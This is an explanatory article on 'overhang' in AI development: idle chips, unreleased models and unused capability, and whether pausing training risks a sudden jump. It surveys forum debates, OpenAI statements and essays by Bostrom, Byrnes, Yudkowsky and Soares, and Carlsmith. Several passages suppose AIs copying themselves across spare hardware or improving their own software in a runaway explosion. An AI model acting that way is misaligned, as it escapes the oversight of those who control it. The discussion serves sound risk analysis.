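# Risk from idle AI capability compared with capability in use

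## What idle AI capability is, and what overhang means

Idle AI capability is the ability of artificial intelligence (AI) systems to do work that nobody is currently having them do. It exists in computer chips that could run AI programs but don't, in finished models that a company keeps to itself, and in publicly sold products whose users ask for only a fraction of what the products can do. People who study the risks of AI disagree about whether such reserves are dangerous. A reserve could come into use all at once, faster than governments, firms and safety researchers can adjust. But a program that is not running does very little, and using every new capability as soon as it exists carries risks too.

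The usual word for a reserve of this kind is "overhang". Writers on AI have used it since about 2010 to mean several different things, and many disputes over whether AI development should speed up or slow down depend on which meaning the speaker has in mind.

### Training, inference and compute

A modern AI model is a very large set of numbers. Its developer sets them through training, a computation that adjusts the numbers step by step until the model performs well. Training can occupy thousands of chips for months. Inference means running the finished model, for instance to answer a question or write software. Training is very expensive and has to happen before anyone can use the model. Each use costs little by comparison, but the total cost of billions of uses is large.

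Both use computing power, or "compute". People measure it by the number of chips installed or the number of operations done. Operations are counted in FLOP, and one FLOP is a single piece of arithmetic, such as an addition or a multiplication. In a training run of 1e26 FLOP, the number of operations is a 1 followed by 26 zeros.

Chips are a stock, which can be counted at a given moment, while the operations they carry out in a month are a flow. Unused computing time can't be saved for later. A chip that sits idle for a year can still run afterward, but the operations it could have carried out that year are lost. Idle hardware therefore accumulates only while people install chips faster than they put them to work. A trained model is a file, so it lasts as long as the disk that stores it.

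### Three stocks

The reserve of hardware for training a new model includes busy chips as well as unused ones. Processors that serve chatbot customers all day count towards it, because their owner could move them to training.

Unreleased models are a separate category, and they are not necessarily idle. The public cannot use them, but their developer may be testing them or using them to write its own code. Abilities of released models that few people use are harder to count than unreleased models, because nobody keeps a list of them and users find out what a model can do largely by trying.

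How much each of these reserves matters depends on how much there is of the others. Chips need a model to run, a model needs chips to run on, and an unused ability needs somebody to think of a use for it. A laboratory that finishes a powerful model could run a great many copies almost at once, but only if enough spare chips were available.

### Where the word came from

"Overhang" first described this pairing of a new program with hardware that can already run it. In *Implications of a software-limited singularity*, presented at a conference in Munich in October 2010, Shulman and Sandberg (2010) discussed an argument that several AI researchers and commentators had made. The argument was that hardware improves exponentially, so processing power beyond that of a human brain would be inexpensive within several decades. Somebody would then probably develop the software for human-level AI within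 another two decades, so human-level AI would arrive before 2060.

Sandberg (2010) summarised the talk in *Why early singularities are softer*, a day after he and Shulman gave it. The weak step in the argument was from hardware to software. Since 1970, hardware capacity had grown a billionfold and the number of people in computer science twentyfold, but machine intelligence had not improved as radically. They suspected that AI depends on rare insights and on experiments that must be done in sequence, so ten thousand people working for one year likely cannot beat a thousand working for ten.

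Their argument about overhang has two cases. If hardware is the bottleneck, the first human-level AI will run on roughly the largest machine its makers can afford. That leaves little computing power for more copies, and an "intelligence explosion" (AI improving AI in a runaway loop) can go no faster than the supply of hardware grows. If software is the bottleneck, hardware will have improved well past what human-level AI needs by the time someone works out how to write the program. Its owners can then immediately run many copies, or faster or bigger ones. Sandberg concluded that an optimist about software should expect an early and fairly gradual explosion, and a pessimist a late and very sharp one. He thought the late, sharp kind was dangerous because societies would be unprepared, there would be little time to make the AIs docile, and whoever was first would have reasons to compromise on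 safety.

The phrase was in use by May 2011, when the blog post *Future technology merger or trainwreck* claimed that every year without the right algorithm added to a "massive hardware overhang", so the first AI would probably run on a computer several orders of magnitude faster than it needed.

The meaning of "overhang" then began to shift. LessWrong, an internet forum that hosted much of the early discussion, has a wiki entry called *Computing Overhang*. It defines an overhang as a situation in which new algorithms can exploit existing computing power far more efficiently than before. Its editors revised it heavily in October 2012, and it cites *Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import*, a chapter that Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon published that year. Chess programs and Watson, IBM's quiz-show machine, had used large computers to search deeper or to run more operations in parallel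 over big databases, and the editors doubted that such brute force was the best use of the hardware. By this definition, an overhang can exist even when every computer is running at full capacity, if the algorithms are inefficient.

In *Why We Need Friendly AI*, Muehlhauser and Bostrom (2014) used "overhang" in its older sense. They imagined computing power continuing to double on schedule while the algorithms for general intelligence prove "fiendishly difficult". In this scenario, cheap hardware is plentiful by the time the software arrives. People or the AIs themselves can copy the program across that hardware, and AIs soon outnumber humans.

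Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, also published in 2014, put the idea in a larger model. In this model, a machine's intelligence improves at a rate equal to the effort applied divided by the resistance of the problem. An overhang is one reason resistance might be low just as AI reaches the human level. Bostrom uses "hardware overhang" in the same sense as Shulman and Sandberg. He adds a "content overhang", which is humanity's accumulated writing that a system could absorb once it reads well enough. He also considers it possible, though less likely, that there is a stock of ready-made improvements to algorithms. He allows that the first human-level machine might instead come from a big project using expensive supercomputers, which nobody could scale up cheaply.

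An early objection appears in the discussion under *Superintelligence 6*, the notes of a reading group on the book. One commenter pointed out that these resources are also useful to machines well below the human level, and asked why a project would reach human-level AI while using so little hardware if hardware is cheap and helpful. Another participant suggested that the ability to use a resource might itself arrive in a jump, but conceded that the jump would then need explaining. The objection has held up at least for text, because developers train language models on much of the internet from the start instead of waiting until the models reach the human level.

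*Hardware overhang* (2018), by the AI forecasting group AI Impacts, most clearly defines the older sense of overhang as a situation where there is already enough hardware to run many powerful AI systems by the time the software exists. As soon as there is one such system, there are probably many. Without an overhang, the software arrives while the hardware to run it is still expensive, so powerful AI stays rare for a while.

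### Four gaps under one name

At least four gaps now go by the name of overhang.

The gap in copies is the difference between the number of copies of a new system that existing hardware could run and the number running on the day the software arrives. The gap in training is the difference between the largest training run that somebody could soon carry out and the largest carried out so far. The training gap can arise even when no software is missing, as long as something, such as a pause, has kept developers' training runs smaller than they could have been.

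LessWrong describes a gap in efficiency, where the first human-level system may make poor use of its hardware and better algorithms could then get far more out of the same chips. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* includes this gap in a quantitative model of what happens once AI systems can do AI research themselves. One input is the distance to the "effective limits" of software, meaning how much more efficient AI programs could become before they reach a fundamental barrier. Progress accelerates only if a parameter, r, is greater than 1, and r falls as easy improvements run out and as researchers working in parallel get in one another's way. The model also assumes that returns worsen as software nears its limits. A large efficiency gap therefore makes a large improvement possible, but that improvement could still be slow.

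The gap in use is the difference between what released models can do and what people ask of them. A firm may pay for a model that can find errors in its accounts but use it only to tidy up emails. The hardware is running and the algorithm is in place, but the user doesn't know or care what else the model could do.

| Gap | What could be | What is | What closes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies | Copies of a new system that existing hardware could run | Copies running when the software arrives | Loading the software onto more chips |
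| Training | Largest training run within reach | Largest training run so far | A decision, money and some engineering |
| Efficiency | What better algorithms would get from the same chips | What the first human-level system gets from them | Research, perhaps by the AI itself |
| Use | Tasks that released models can do | Tasks that people give them | Users' learning, and better tools |

The claim that there is no overhang can be true of training but false of running copies. Suppose a laboratory has just finished a training run of 1e27 FLOP in a hundred days, using every chip it could buy, rent or borrow. It has no overhang in training, since no larger run is possible. But it does have one in copies. A hundred days is 8.64 million seconds, so the laboratory's chips perform about 1.2e20 operations a second. If one running copy of the new model needs 1e15 operations a second, the same chips can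 run more than 100,000 copies on the day training ends.

The same arithmetic undermines half of the 2010 argument. Sandberg expected that an AI built at the limit of affordable hardware would leave little computing power for further copies. That follows if building and running the system take similar amounts of hardware. When training takes vastly more, the machines used for training can later run many copies, so more copies could run than are running, even if the software arrives early.

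### Measuring the gap

For the gaps that come down to compute there is a simple measure:

overhang = log₁₀(compute that could be used / compute used)

The overhang is measured in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. If the largest training runs use 1e26 FLOP when 1e27 is within reach, the overhang is one order of magnitude. An overhang of zero means that nothing is in reserve. If the largest runs normally grew fourfold a year, an overhang of one order of magnitude would equal about twenty months of normal growth that could happen all at once.

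A figure for overhang means little unless it comes with an actor and a deadline, because the phrase "could be used" leaves both open. Suppose the developer of that 1e26 run owns enough chips to do 3e26 in the same number of months, could do 1e27 if it rented more, and could reach 1e28 if a government requisitioned the country's data centres on its behalf. Its overhang is then about half an order of magnitude with its own chips, one order with the rented chips, and two with the requisitioned data centres.

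The FLOP measure can also include efficiency, so an algorithm that reaches the same result with a tenth of the compute counts as one order of magnitude. But it doesn't measure how much of a model's capability people use, so it leaves out the things users haven't thought to ask for.

### The proposal to drop the word

A short forum post, *Taboo "compute overhang"*, proposes that people avoid the term or define it each time they use it. Its author had asked some friends what "hardware overhang" meant and got different answers. The most common answer was that enough hardware for human-level AI already exists. The author thinks this idea is not useful and explains in the discussion below the post that, with arbitrarily good methods, very little hardware would be enough to train human-level AI, so a statement about hardware is meaningful only relative to a given state of the algorithms. How much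 hardware a laboratory is using, and how much it could use if it wanted, matter more for forecasts and decisions than the world's total supply. If the term must have one official definition, the post suggests that an overhang exists to the extent that the largest training runs could quickly be scaled up.

Several people replied. One defended a narrower version of the idea the author had rejected, which was that one or a few findable insights might let somebody build artificial general intelligence (AGI, a system about as capable as a person in all areas) with much less compute than the largest runs to date. The commenter admitted that this is fuzzy, because nobody knows how long an insight will take to find. Another commenter agreed that people should define "overhang" and listed seven separate things they had been using the word to mean. These included the chance of a breakthrough by people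 far from the big laboratories, the prospects of controlling AI by controlling compute, and the difference between the cost of building a system and the cost of running one.

In the most substantial reply, a commenter noted that Bostrom had been writing about what happens after AGI exists, which has little to do with the candidate definition. The commenter suggested two terms. A pre-AGI overhang exists if somebody could find an algorithm that leads to AGI before developers have scaled training runs to the largest size attainable in the short term. A post-AGI overhang is the room that the first AGI would have to improve its own software. The commenter had first described the post-AGI overhang as a gap in compute but, when asked to explain, changed this to a gap in how much intelligence a system gets from a fixed amount of compute. Under the revised definition, shorter timelines to AGI mean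 a smaller overhang, which the commenter thought might be what Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had meant. OpenAI argued in 2023 that an earlier arrival could be safer partly because less unused compute would have built up.

The definition proposed in the post is the most practical, because researchers can estimate the gap it describes from what laboratories own and what they spend. But if it were the only definition of overhang, there would be no name for the original worry, that many copies of an AI could suddenly appear. Writers can say in a few words which gap they mean.

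Even with clearer terms, people disagree about whether the same capability poses a different risk when it is idle than when it is in use. Two worlds could have the same chips, models and abilities, but most of this capability is idle in one and all of it is in use in the other. Some people fear the idle capability more because it could come into use suddenly. Others fear the use, along with the further development it pays for. Still others would put existing models to work but halt the creation of new ones.

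## The case that unused capacity is the greater danger

People who fear idle capability more point out that a ban on building or using AI does not stop everything that AI depends on. Suppose governments forbid developers to train models larger than their current ones. Chipmakers still improve their chips, because computer games and existing AI products need them. Researchers still find better algorithms by working on small models, and investors still have money to spend. When the ban expires or one country breaks it, the next training run uses the better chips, the better algorithms and the available money, and models suddenly become much more capable. Safety researchers have had no chance to study the levels of ability in between, network defenders have never faced attacks from models at those levels, and legislators have to write rules for systems that are new to them.

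*Against “argument from overhang risk”*, a forum post drafted in August 2023, attacks this argument but first illustrates it with a simple example in which capability rises ten points over ten time steps. Without restraint, developers gain one point per step, and researchers have a full step to work with each new generation of models. If a pause instead holds capability at zero through the ninth step, developers gain all ten points in the tenth. The pause doesn't delay the final level of capability, but it leaves researchers only one step to work with all those models instead of ten.

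### Altman's statement of 2023

Sam Altman made the best-known version of this argument in February 2023, in OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond*. He wrote that many at OpenAI thought the safest combination was a short timeline, in which AGI arrives soon, and a slow takeoff, in which far more powerful systems follow it gradually. He argued that developers would find it easier to coordinate if AGI came soon, and that takeoff would probably be slower "due to less of a compute overhang" (reproduced in the LessWrong post *Sam Altman planning for AGI and beyond*). A slow takeoff would give developers time to solve safety problems by experiment and society time to adapt.

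Altman's case for hurrying is that a long wait makes a slow takeoff less likely. He did not need to claim that a short timeline is good in itself. A slow takeoff after a long wait would allow just as much time to adjust, and more time to prepare.

OpenAI applied similar reasoning to the release of models. It planned to deploy a series of increasingly powerful systems, because a gradual transition would let people experience the benefits and harms and let governments regulate while the stakes were fairly low. It wanted to avoid situations with only "one shot to get it right". It said it would significantly change these plans if the harms of deployment, such as helping malicious users or speeding up an unsafe race, outweighed the benefits.

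The phrase about overhang confused some readers. In the discussion under *Sam Altman planning for AGI and beyond*, one commenter pointed out that if AGI arrives very soon, developers will not yet have used as much compute as they could, so the overhang should be large. Another replied that Altman was probably thinking of a delay. If everyone stopped working on AGI for ten years, hardware would improve so much that AGI might run on a small cluster of machines or even a laptop. The first commenter then distinguished between developers working on AGI for ten years and developers stopping for ten years, then building it almost immediately. Altman's argument is much stronger in the second case, where hardware improves for a decade and nobody uses it to build larger models.

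### OpenAI's position since then

OpenAI still favours gradual change. The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts away from sudden AGI breakthrough theory* describes a later blog post in which the company said it expected steady progress towards AGI, with no single moment of arrival, and wanted to learn about safety from systems in use. In November 2025, OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* (2025) called for AI at about the current level to spread everywhere. Two months later, OpenAI's *AI for self empowerment* (2026) urged the world to track the "capability overhang", which it defined as the gap between what AI can do and the value people get from it. This definition concerns benefits that people have yet to collect, whereas Altman's worry in 2023 was about hardware.

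OpenAI also talks much more about slowing down. In June 2026, its *Built for broad benefit* proposed an international organisation that could coordinate a slowdown of the most advanced development when necessary. In August, OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas*. On 6 September, Constantin's *An OpenAI slowdown, argued by the man running research* (2026) reported that the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had called for the whole industry to slow down. In his essay, which OpenAI published, Pachocki wrote that the company would "unilaterally withhold further scaling as needed". Within a week, Altman had told staff that OpenAI was open to slowing development, possibly together with other laboratories, according to a Bloomberg report relayed in The News International's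 *Why Sam Altman is suddenly talking about slowing down AI?* (2026).

These statements do not necessarily contradict the one from 2023, which already said that developers would need to slow down together "at critical junctures". A developer could move quickly while models are weak, so that little hardware is left in reserve, and slow down once they become dangerous. But by then the world may have far more chips, and a slowdown would create the kind of reserve that Altman hoped to avoid by moving quickly.

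OpenAI's pursuit of chips makes this difficulty worse. *Sam Altman's chip ambitions undercut OpenAI's safety* contrasts Altman's argument about overhang with his plans to make more chips. In the discussion below the piece, its author later put the compute deals OpenAI secured in 2025 at up to $1.5 trillion. That is a critic's upper figure, and far fewer chips may be installed than the deals cover.

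OpenAI could answer that chips it uses immediately are not idle, and that no gap in training opens up if its training runs grow as fast as its supply of chips. This answer holds only while training continues. Every additional chip increases the size of the first run after a pause and the number of copies of the next model that OpenAI could run. The chip purchases therefore fit Altman's argument only if nobody has to stop training, and OpenAI now says it may have to stop.

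### A three-year pause in numbers

A commenter under *Against “argument from overhang risk”* estimated how large the jump would be if developers stopped their largest training runs for three years while nearly everything else continued. In this example, Nvidia releases three new generations of its top graphics card during the pause. The commenter noted that the 4090 card was four times as good at running AI models as the 3090, so three more such gains would give 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 times as much computing for the same money. Algorithms had improved even faster than hardware in the past, so the commenter allowed another factor of 64 for them. Spending on the largest training run had been tripling every year, but the commenter assumed that the amount companies were willing to spend would only double each year, which gives a factor of 8 over three years. The first run after the pause would then be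 equivalent to one 64 × 64 × 8 = 32,768 times as large as the last run before it.

At the commenter's rates, the inputs grow 32-fold a year, so over three years they grow 32,768-fold with or without a pause. After a pause, developers take the whole increase in one step instead of spreading it over a series of models.

The hardware factor is too high even if every generation of chips is four times as good as the last. Nvidia released the 3090 in 2020, the 4090 in 2022 and the 5090 in early 2025, so three years cover about one and a half generations. That makes the hardware factor 4^1.5, or 8. If algorithms improve only as fast as this slower hardware, the total falls to 512.

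OpenAI estimated a much faster rate in November 2025, saying that the cost of a given level of intelligence had fallen about 40-fold a year over the last few years. Over three years that is a factor of 64,000 for hardware and algorithms together, or 512,000 once spending has doubled three times. But this rate describes the price of using models, so it can't simply be applied to training. Prices also fall when companies accept lower profits or use a large model to teach a small one, and that kind of teaching would yield less if nobody could train larger models.

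| Assumptions for three years | Hardware | Algorithms | Spending | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual chip releases, algorithms keep pace with them | 8 | 8 | 8 | 512 |
| Actual chip releases, the commenter's rate for algorithms | 8 | 64 | 8 | 4,096 |
| The commenter's original figures | 64 | 64 | 8 | 32,768 |
| OpenAI's price estimate | 64,000 for both | | 8 | 512,000 |

Algorithms account for most of the spread in the totals. If hardware gained only 40 per cent a year, its factor over three years would be 2.7 instead of 8, and the first two totals would fall to about a third of their size. The factor for algorithms could be 8 or 64, and if OpenAI's price estimate applied to training, it would be in the thousands. The size of the jump therefore depends heavily on how much research on algorithms continues during the pause.

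That in turn depends on what the pause forbids. Another commenter in the same discussion thought that halting only the largest training runs would leave about 90 per cent of the overhang problem in place, because existing models are valuable enough to keep investors interested and the pace of hardware progress depends more on the supply chain than on demand from a few laboratories. Companies that were behind could also use the pause to learn what the leaders already knew, so more would be ready to race when it ended. A third participant added that spending on chip research would take a few years to fall because of existing commitments. The post's author disagrees and expects a pause to slow all of these inputs.

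### A million copies

A sudden increase can also come from running more AIs at once. A LessWrong contributor estimated how many could run using the example of Llama 3 70B, a Meta language model with 70 billion parameters (the numbers set during training). Meta trained it on a cluster of about 24,000 Nvidia H100 chips. One H100 running the finished model can produce about 2,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) a second when it handles many requests together. If each copy of the model works at 40 tokens a second, a chip can run 50 copies and the cluster can run about 1.2 million.

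The contributor assumed that the same ratio would hold for an AGI-level model. Its developer would then have the hardware for about a million human-level workers as soon as training finished. These workers would have identical weights, so the developer could give all of them any skill that one learned through further training. Specialised chips might also make each copy think ten times as fast.

The main technical objection is that each copy needs its own working memory, even when copies on the same chip share the model's weights. The amount is small for a short question but large when an AI has to keep track of months of work. One commenter imagined a model with 100 trillion parameters in which each copy's working memory is 1 per cent of the model's size. At one byte per parameter, that is a terabyte per copy, or the memory of about a dozen 80-gigabyte chips. A million copies would need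 more than ten million chips.

Another commenter replied that companies charge only three to five times as much for text a model writes as for text it reads, so running models can't be vastly less efficient than the estimate assumes. The first answered that these prices reflect what customers currently ask for, which is mostly short tasks. Both may be right, since the estimate is reasonable for brief tasks but could be far too high for AIs that take over a whole job.

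Other objections were about what a million copies would achieve. The world already has eight billion human minds, and a million more might not transform it. Identical copies would share the same blind spots, and large groups of people are often not much cleverer than their best members because coordination is hard. The estimate's author thought copies would cooperate better than people do, and one commenter expected them to start by improving their own software. Even 1 per cent of 1.2 million copies would be 12,000 workers, all starting on the same day and able to work around the clock.

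Public figures for more recent models are rough. Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, reports that developers commonly train the most advanced models on tens of thousands of chips, while each running instance needs only a few dozen. At 50 chips per instance, a cluster of 50,000 chips could run 1,000 instances. Each instance can serve many users at once, so if each handled 100 tasks at a time, the cluster would handle 100,000. A better estimate would need a particular new model's chip count and running speed, which developers seldom publish.

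### Train once, deploy many

Epoch AI's "train once, deploy many" argument links the number of copies to the quality of the model. A company has to pay to train each new employee, but it can train a model once and run as many copies as its chips allow, so it can afford to spend far more on training the model. If its supply of chips doubles, it can run twice as many copies and also train a better model, so its output more than doubles.

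The size of this effect follows from two assumptions. Let T be the compute used to train the model, I the compute used to run it, and f(T, I) the output. First, twice as many copies do twice as much work, so f(T, I) = g(T) × I for some function g. Second, a developer can divide T by any number x and keep output the same by multiplying I by x^c, where c is a constant. Setting x equal to T gives f(T, I) = f(1, I × T^c), which equals g(1) × I × T^c by the first assumption. Output is therefore proportional to I × T^c.

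Epoch AI thinks c is about 1, though with a lot of uncertainty. In its worked example, a developer uses 1e26 FLOP for training and another 1e26 for running the model. Doubling only the compute for running the model doubles output, while doubling both quadruples it. If the output is more chips, growth speeds up because each doubling of the stock of chips makes the next one come sooner.

The formula also suggests that a pause in training is less likely to end in a huge jump in output if people keep putting existing models to use. Suppose the supply of chips grows tenfold while a rule forbids larger training runs. Developers can run ten times as many copies of the old model, so output rises tenfold during the pause. When the rule ends, they can train with ten times as much compute, which raises output by another factor of ten. If the rule had also stopped them from running more copies, output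 would rise a hundredfold after it ended.

Epoch AI expects developers to be able to trade off compute between training and running models only over a few orders of magnitude, and for any task, more training probably stops helping at some point. The formula also assumes that prices don't change, although a large increase in AI output would lower the price of whatever the AIs produce.

### A new algorithm in a world full of chips

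Hardware can also get ahead of its use without any pause. In 2010 Shulman and Sandberg expected this if the software for human-level AI turned out to be hard to find. Byrnes (2025) defends a modern version in *Foom & Doom 1*. He believes that large language models, the technology behind chatbots, will never reach superintelligence, and that somebody will eventually discover a different and much more efficient kind of algorithm.

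His main evidence is the human brain. He thinks human intelligence comes mostly from the cortex, which he describes as a more or less uniform learning algorithm. The brain's design has to be simple enough to fit in the genome, yet it enabled people to invent farming, computers and rockets without any redesign. Nobody knows how the cortex works, so there is at least one powerful learning algorithm left to discover.

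Byrnes guesses, based on what he thinks the brain computes, that one consumer graphics card would be enough to train a human-level AI, perhaps in a couple of weeks, and run it at human speed. He expects superintelligence to follow the first impressive results within zero to two years, after no more than about 30 person-years of research. By then, the world's existing chips could run hundreds of millions of such AIs, and tens of thousands of companies and groups could train one. Even if a leading group kept its algorithm secret and deliberately went slowly, it could delay superintelligence by months at best.

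The early objection to Bostrom's overhang applies here too, since weaker AIs would already benefit from scale, speed and copying. Byrnes replies that gradual progress requires a bottleneck that takes a long time to remove, and he can't think of one for this type of AI. He compares it to AlphaZero, a program that learned board games from scratch by playing against itself. Getting such a program to the level of a skilled human is hard, but making it far better than any human then takes very little extra work.

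One reader asked whether existing chips would suit such a different algorithm. Byrnes answered that graphics chips probably wouldn't be ideal but would work well enough once researchers had adapted the software, which he expected them to do early on. Graphics chips were designed for drawing pictures and turned out to be good for AI. Another participant agreed in general but thought the adaptation might take years if the algorithm's first version was very inefficient. The more closely chipmakers design their products around language models, the fewer of those chips a very different algorithm could use.

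The brain shows that an efficient algorithm is possible, but not that researchers will find one suddenly. Byrnes concedes that technologies with extreme profit potential rarely make such sudden leaps. He doesn't try to prove in the essay that language models will fall short, and he expects events to settle the question fairly soon.

If Byrnes is right, the danger comes from chips already in use for something else, and running more language models would not reduce it. Success with language models leads companies to buy more chips, which the new algorithm could also run on. His version therefore does not support Altman's case for hurrying. Byrnes would rather AGI came later, to leave more time for safety research.

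### What the case depends on

The argument that a pause is dangerous because it ends in a jump relies on several premises:

1. Chips, algorithms and money continue to accumulate during the pause at close to their normal rate.
2. The pause ends abruptly. If governments lifted it in stages, developers would use up the reserve in stages too.
3. Developers can turn the reserve into more capable models very quickly. *Against “argument from overhang risk”* points out that many people who make this argument expect only a couple of years between fairly advanced models and superintelligence anyway. If catching up took just as long, the pause would cost them none of that time.
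4. More compute brings a comparable increase in ability, and AI becomes dangerous somewhere within that increase.
5. Work with weaker models teaches researchers things that remain true of dangerous ones, and institutions use the time to adapt.
6. A month spent with nearly dangerous models is worth more than a month spent with today's.

In Byrnes's version, the danger could arise without a pause, from an undiscovered algorithm that is far more efficient than today's, runs on existing chips, and improves too quickly for anyone to adjust along the way.

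The less of the delay developers recover, the more valuable the later months must be for the pause to be harmful. Suppose a six-month pause speeds up later progress enough that researchers lose three months with nearly dangerous models. The pause is then harmful only if each of those three months is worth more than two months of the pause. The later months would have to be many times as valuable if developers recovered almost nothing, but only slightly more valuable if they caught up completely, as in the ten-step example.

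## The case that use and development are the greater danger

People who worry less about idle capability argue that a pause delays dangerous AI, and that a rebound cancels this gain only if developers catch up completely. They also believe that using AI pays for developing it. If so, a world that uses every new ability will reach the dangerous ones sooner than a world that leaves some unused.

### Delay and rebound

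*Against “argument from overhang risk”*, the forum post with the ten-step example, separates the claim that the overhang makes a pause worse than no pause from the claim that it makes a pause less useful than it looks, which is much easier to accept. If developers recover two years of a three-year pause by moving faster afterwards, dangerous AI still arrives a year later than it would have without the pause.

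The stronger claim is true only if two conditions hold. The first is that most progress on alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the aims people intend) comes from studying models close to superhuman. The second is that the rebound is so fast that, when models reach a given level of ability, researchers have made less progress on alignment than they would have without the pause. The post sets the first condition aside and disputes the second.

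The case begins with the presumption that a pause's direct effect, delay, outweighs its indirect effect, a rebound that happens only because of the delay. Indirect effects are sometimes larger. A wider road can attract so much extra traffic that journeys take longer, but a planner would want figures before assuming so. The presumption means only that people who fear a rebound must produce figures, and they have produced some, including the estimate of a roughly 32,000-fold increase after three years.

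The value of the delay depends on when superintelligence would otherwise come. A three-year pause gives researchers time they would never have had if superintelligence is two years away, but if it is thirty years away, a pause today only gives them three more years to work with models that may have little in common with the dangerous ones.

### What a pause does to demand

The post's main argument is that a pause slows the growth of the reserve. It lists three inputs to AI progress: hardware, algorithms and supporting infrastructure, which includes the tools for very large training runs and the concentration of very able people. If laboratories can't train larger models, they have less reason to pay for any of these. Chipmakers then invest less in new designs and factories, and fewer people enter the field.

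The post also expects many of the steps to depend on one another. Engineers learn what goes wrong in a training run on half a million chips by attempting one, and they need those lessons before they can attempt a run on five million. Such steps take time even when the chips are already available.

A modest drop in demand would make the jump much smaller, because the inputs compound. The 32,000-fold estimate amounts to fifteen doublings in three years. If the pause halved the rate of doubling, there would be seven and a half doublings and the jump would be about 180-fold, which is still very large.

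The evidence that demand matters this much is thin. The post treats the 2023 shortage of AI chips as strong evidence against a sudden spike, but a commenter thought it supported the opposite conclusion. The reply was that the manufacturer had expanded cautiously even in a boom, so it would be even more cautious if its largest customers cut their orders. The commenter suggested other explanations for the slow expansion, such as physical limits on how fast anyone can build factories and a near-monopolist's interest in keeping supply tight. A shortage also means that other buyers are waiting, so if laboratories ordered fewer chips, those buyers might take them, and production would hardly fall at first.

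The last step concerns speed, because researchers would lose no time with nearly dangerous models if the rebound were as slow as the normal final approach to superintelligence. If that approach would have taken two years and developers exploit the reserve in six months, researchers lose eighteen months, which the pause has to make up for. According to the post, it is doubtful that anyone could use up a sizeable reserve in months, because many steps have to happen in sequence.

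This reasoning is strongest against people who expect a short gap between nearly dangerous models and superintelligence. Someone who expects the gap to last ten years could lose eight of them if a rebound closed it in two. The post calls such a long gap implausible but acknowledges that it gives no argument for this.

### Keeping the hardware busy

Altman's case for hurrying assumes that progress stays gradual if the most capable AIs already run on much of the world's hardware. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares reject this assumption. Their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (September 2025) argues that superintelligence built with current methods would kill everyone. The book's online supplement answers the overhang argument in an entry titled *Isn’t it important to race ahead because of “hardware overhang”?*.

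Yudkowsky and Soares think intelligence probably has thresholds beyond which further gains have much larger effects than earlier ones. The change from chimpanzee-level to human-level intelligence was gradual from one generation to the next but quick by the standards of evolution, and industrialisation was faster still. Other animals had no chance to adapt to either. An AI that needed a large fraction of the world's computing power might likewise find algorithms and chip designs that soon allowed a thousand faster and smarter AIs to run. Yudkowsky and Soares see plenty of room for such efficiency gains, because a modern data centre uses as much power as a small city, while a human being uses about as much as a large light bulb.

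Their other point about hardware is that even a laboratory that has kept every chip busy can run a great many copies of the model once training ends.

The comparison with animals is loose, since animals could not study humans or make rules for them. A threshold also does not make idle chips harmless, because a laboratory that crosses it with a large reserve can run more copies of its AI than one with a small reserve. But using those chips to serve customers in the meantime gives little protection, because the laboratory can redirect the chips, and its reserve grows if it spends the customers' payments on more of them.

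Yudkowsky and Soares also doubt that a steady supply of stronger models would teach people to make them safe. An AI's aims emerge from training rather than from code that developers write line by line, and in their view nobody is close to being able to make an AI care reliably about what its designers want. Growing more AIs as early as possible doesn't solve that problem. They also think alignment work has to proceed in sequence, so having many new models to study would not shorten it much. OpenAI's plan of learning from gradual release depends on the opposite view, that lessons from weaker systems carry over to stronger ones. If few of them do, starting early uses up time and teaches developers very little about making stronger systems safe.

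### Pricing a year of delay

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher at Anthropic who writes on this subject in a personal capacity, published an essay on restraint in March 2026. He is less certain than Yudkowsky and Soares that stopping is always right, and he tries to work out what a year of delay has to achieve.

Delay does harm even if everybody cooperates perfectly. About 60 million people, or 0.75 per cent of the world's population, die each year, and a safe superintelligence might prevent many of those deaths. Something other than AI, such as an engineered pandemic or a nuclear war, could also destroy civilisation, and Carlsmith puts this risk at about 0.1 per cent a year. Even if safe superintelligence removed both dangers, another year of delay would be worthwhile as long as it lowered the risk of an AI catastrophe by somewhere between 0.1 and 1 percentage point.

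Whether a delay is worthwhile depends on how quickly that risk is falling. If a year of safety research cut it from 20 per cent to 18, the delay would easily be worthwhile. If the risk had already fallen to 5 per cent and another year would bring it only to 4.95, the delay would not be worthwhile on either measure. On these assumptions, Carlsmith thinks at least a few years of delay are likely to be worthwhile, and possibly many more. He discusses a 2026 analysis by Bostrom that counts only the interests of people alive today and generally supports much shorter delays, of a few years at most.

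In this calculation, an overhang reduces the benefit of delay. If a year of research lowers the risk by two points but the faster rebound adds half a point, the delay still lowers the risk by a point and a half. The delay would be harmful only if the rebound added back nearly all the risk that the research had removed.

Carlsmith accepts that an overhang could harm a civilisation that has not adapted to the accumulated progress, but he worries more about other dangers of restraining AI development. An international body strong enough to restrain the United States and China might concentrate power dangerously, particularly if all advanced development moved into one project. Democracies could lose their lead to authoritarian states. A clumsy attempt at restraint could also cause a political backlash without making anyone safer.

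He also disputes the idea that every country will race whatever its rivals do. In his example, the chance of extinction is 50 per cent if your country builds superintelligence first, 60 per cent if its rival does, and 10 per cent if both go slowly. Racing is the better choice if the rival races, but if the rival holds back, racing adds 40 percentage points to the risk, and winning may not be worth that. Both countries can therefore hold back, as long as each believes the other will keep doing so. This matters for overhang because people usually fear that somebody else will exploit the unused capability if cautious countries do not. Some governments may not believe in the danger, though, and would race anyway.

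Better algorithms limit how long restraint can last. Carlsmith uses an estimate by Ho and colleagues (2024) that the compute needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. A rogue project with a tenth of the leader's compute needs 3.3 halvings to match a leader that has stopped, which takes about 27 months. With a hundredth of the compute, it needs about 53 months. The estimate's margin of error runs from five to fourteen months per halving, so the 27 months could be between 17 and 46. Algorithmic research might slow during a pause because fewer chips would be available for experiments, or speed up because AI systems were doing it. Inspectors can find data centres much more easily than people working on algorithms. Carlsmith concludes that a large coalition could probably maintain restraint for a few years but might well fail to maintain it for decades.

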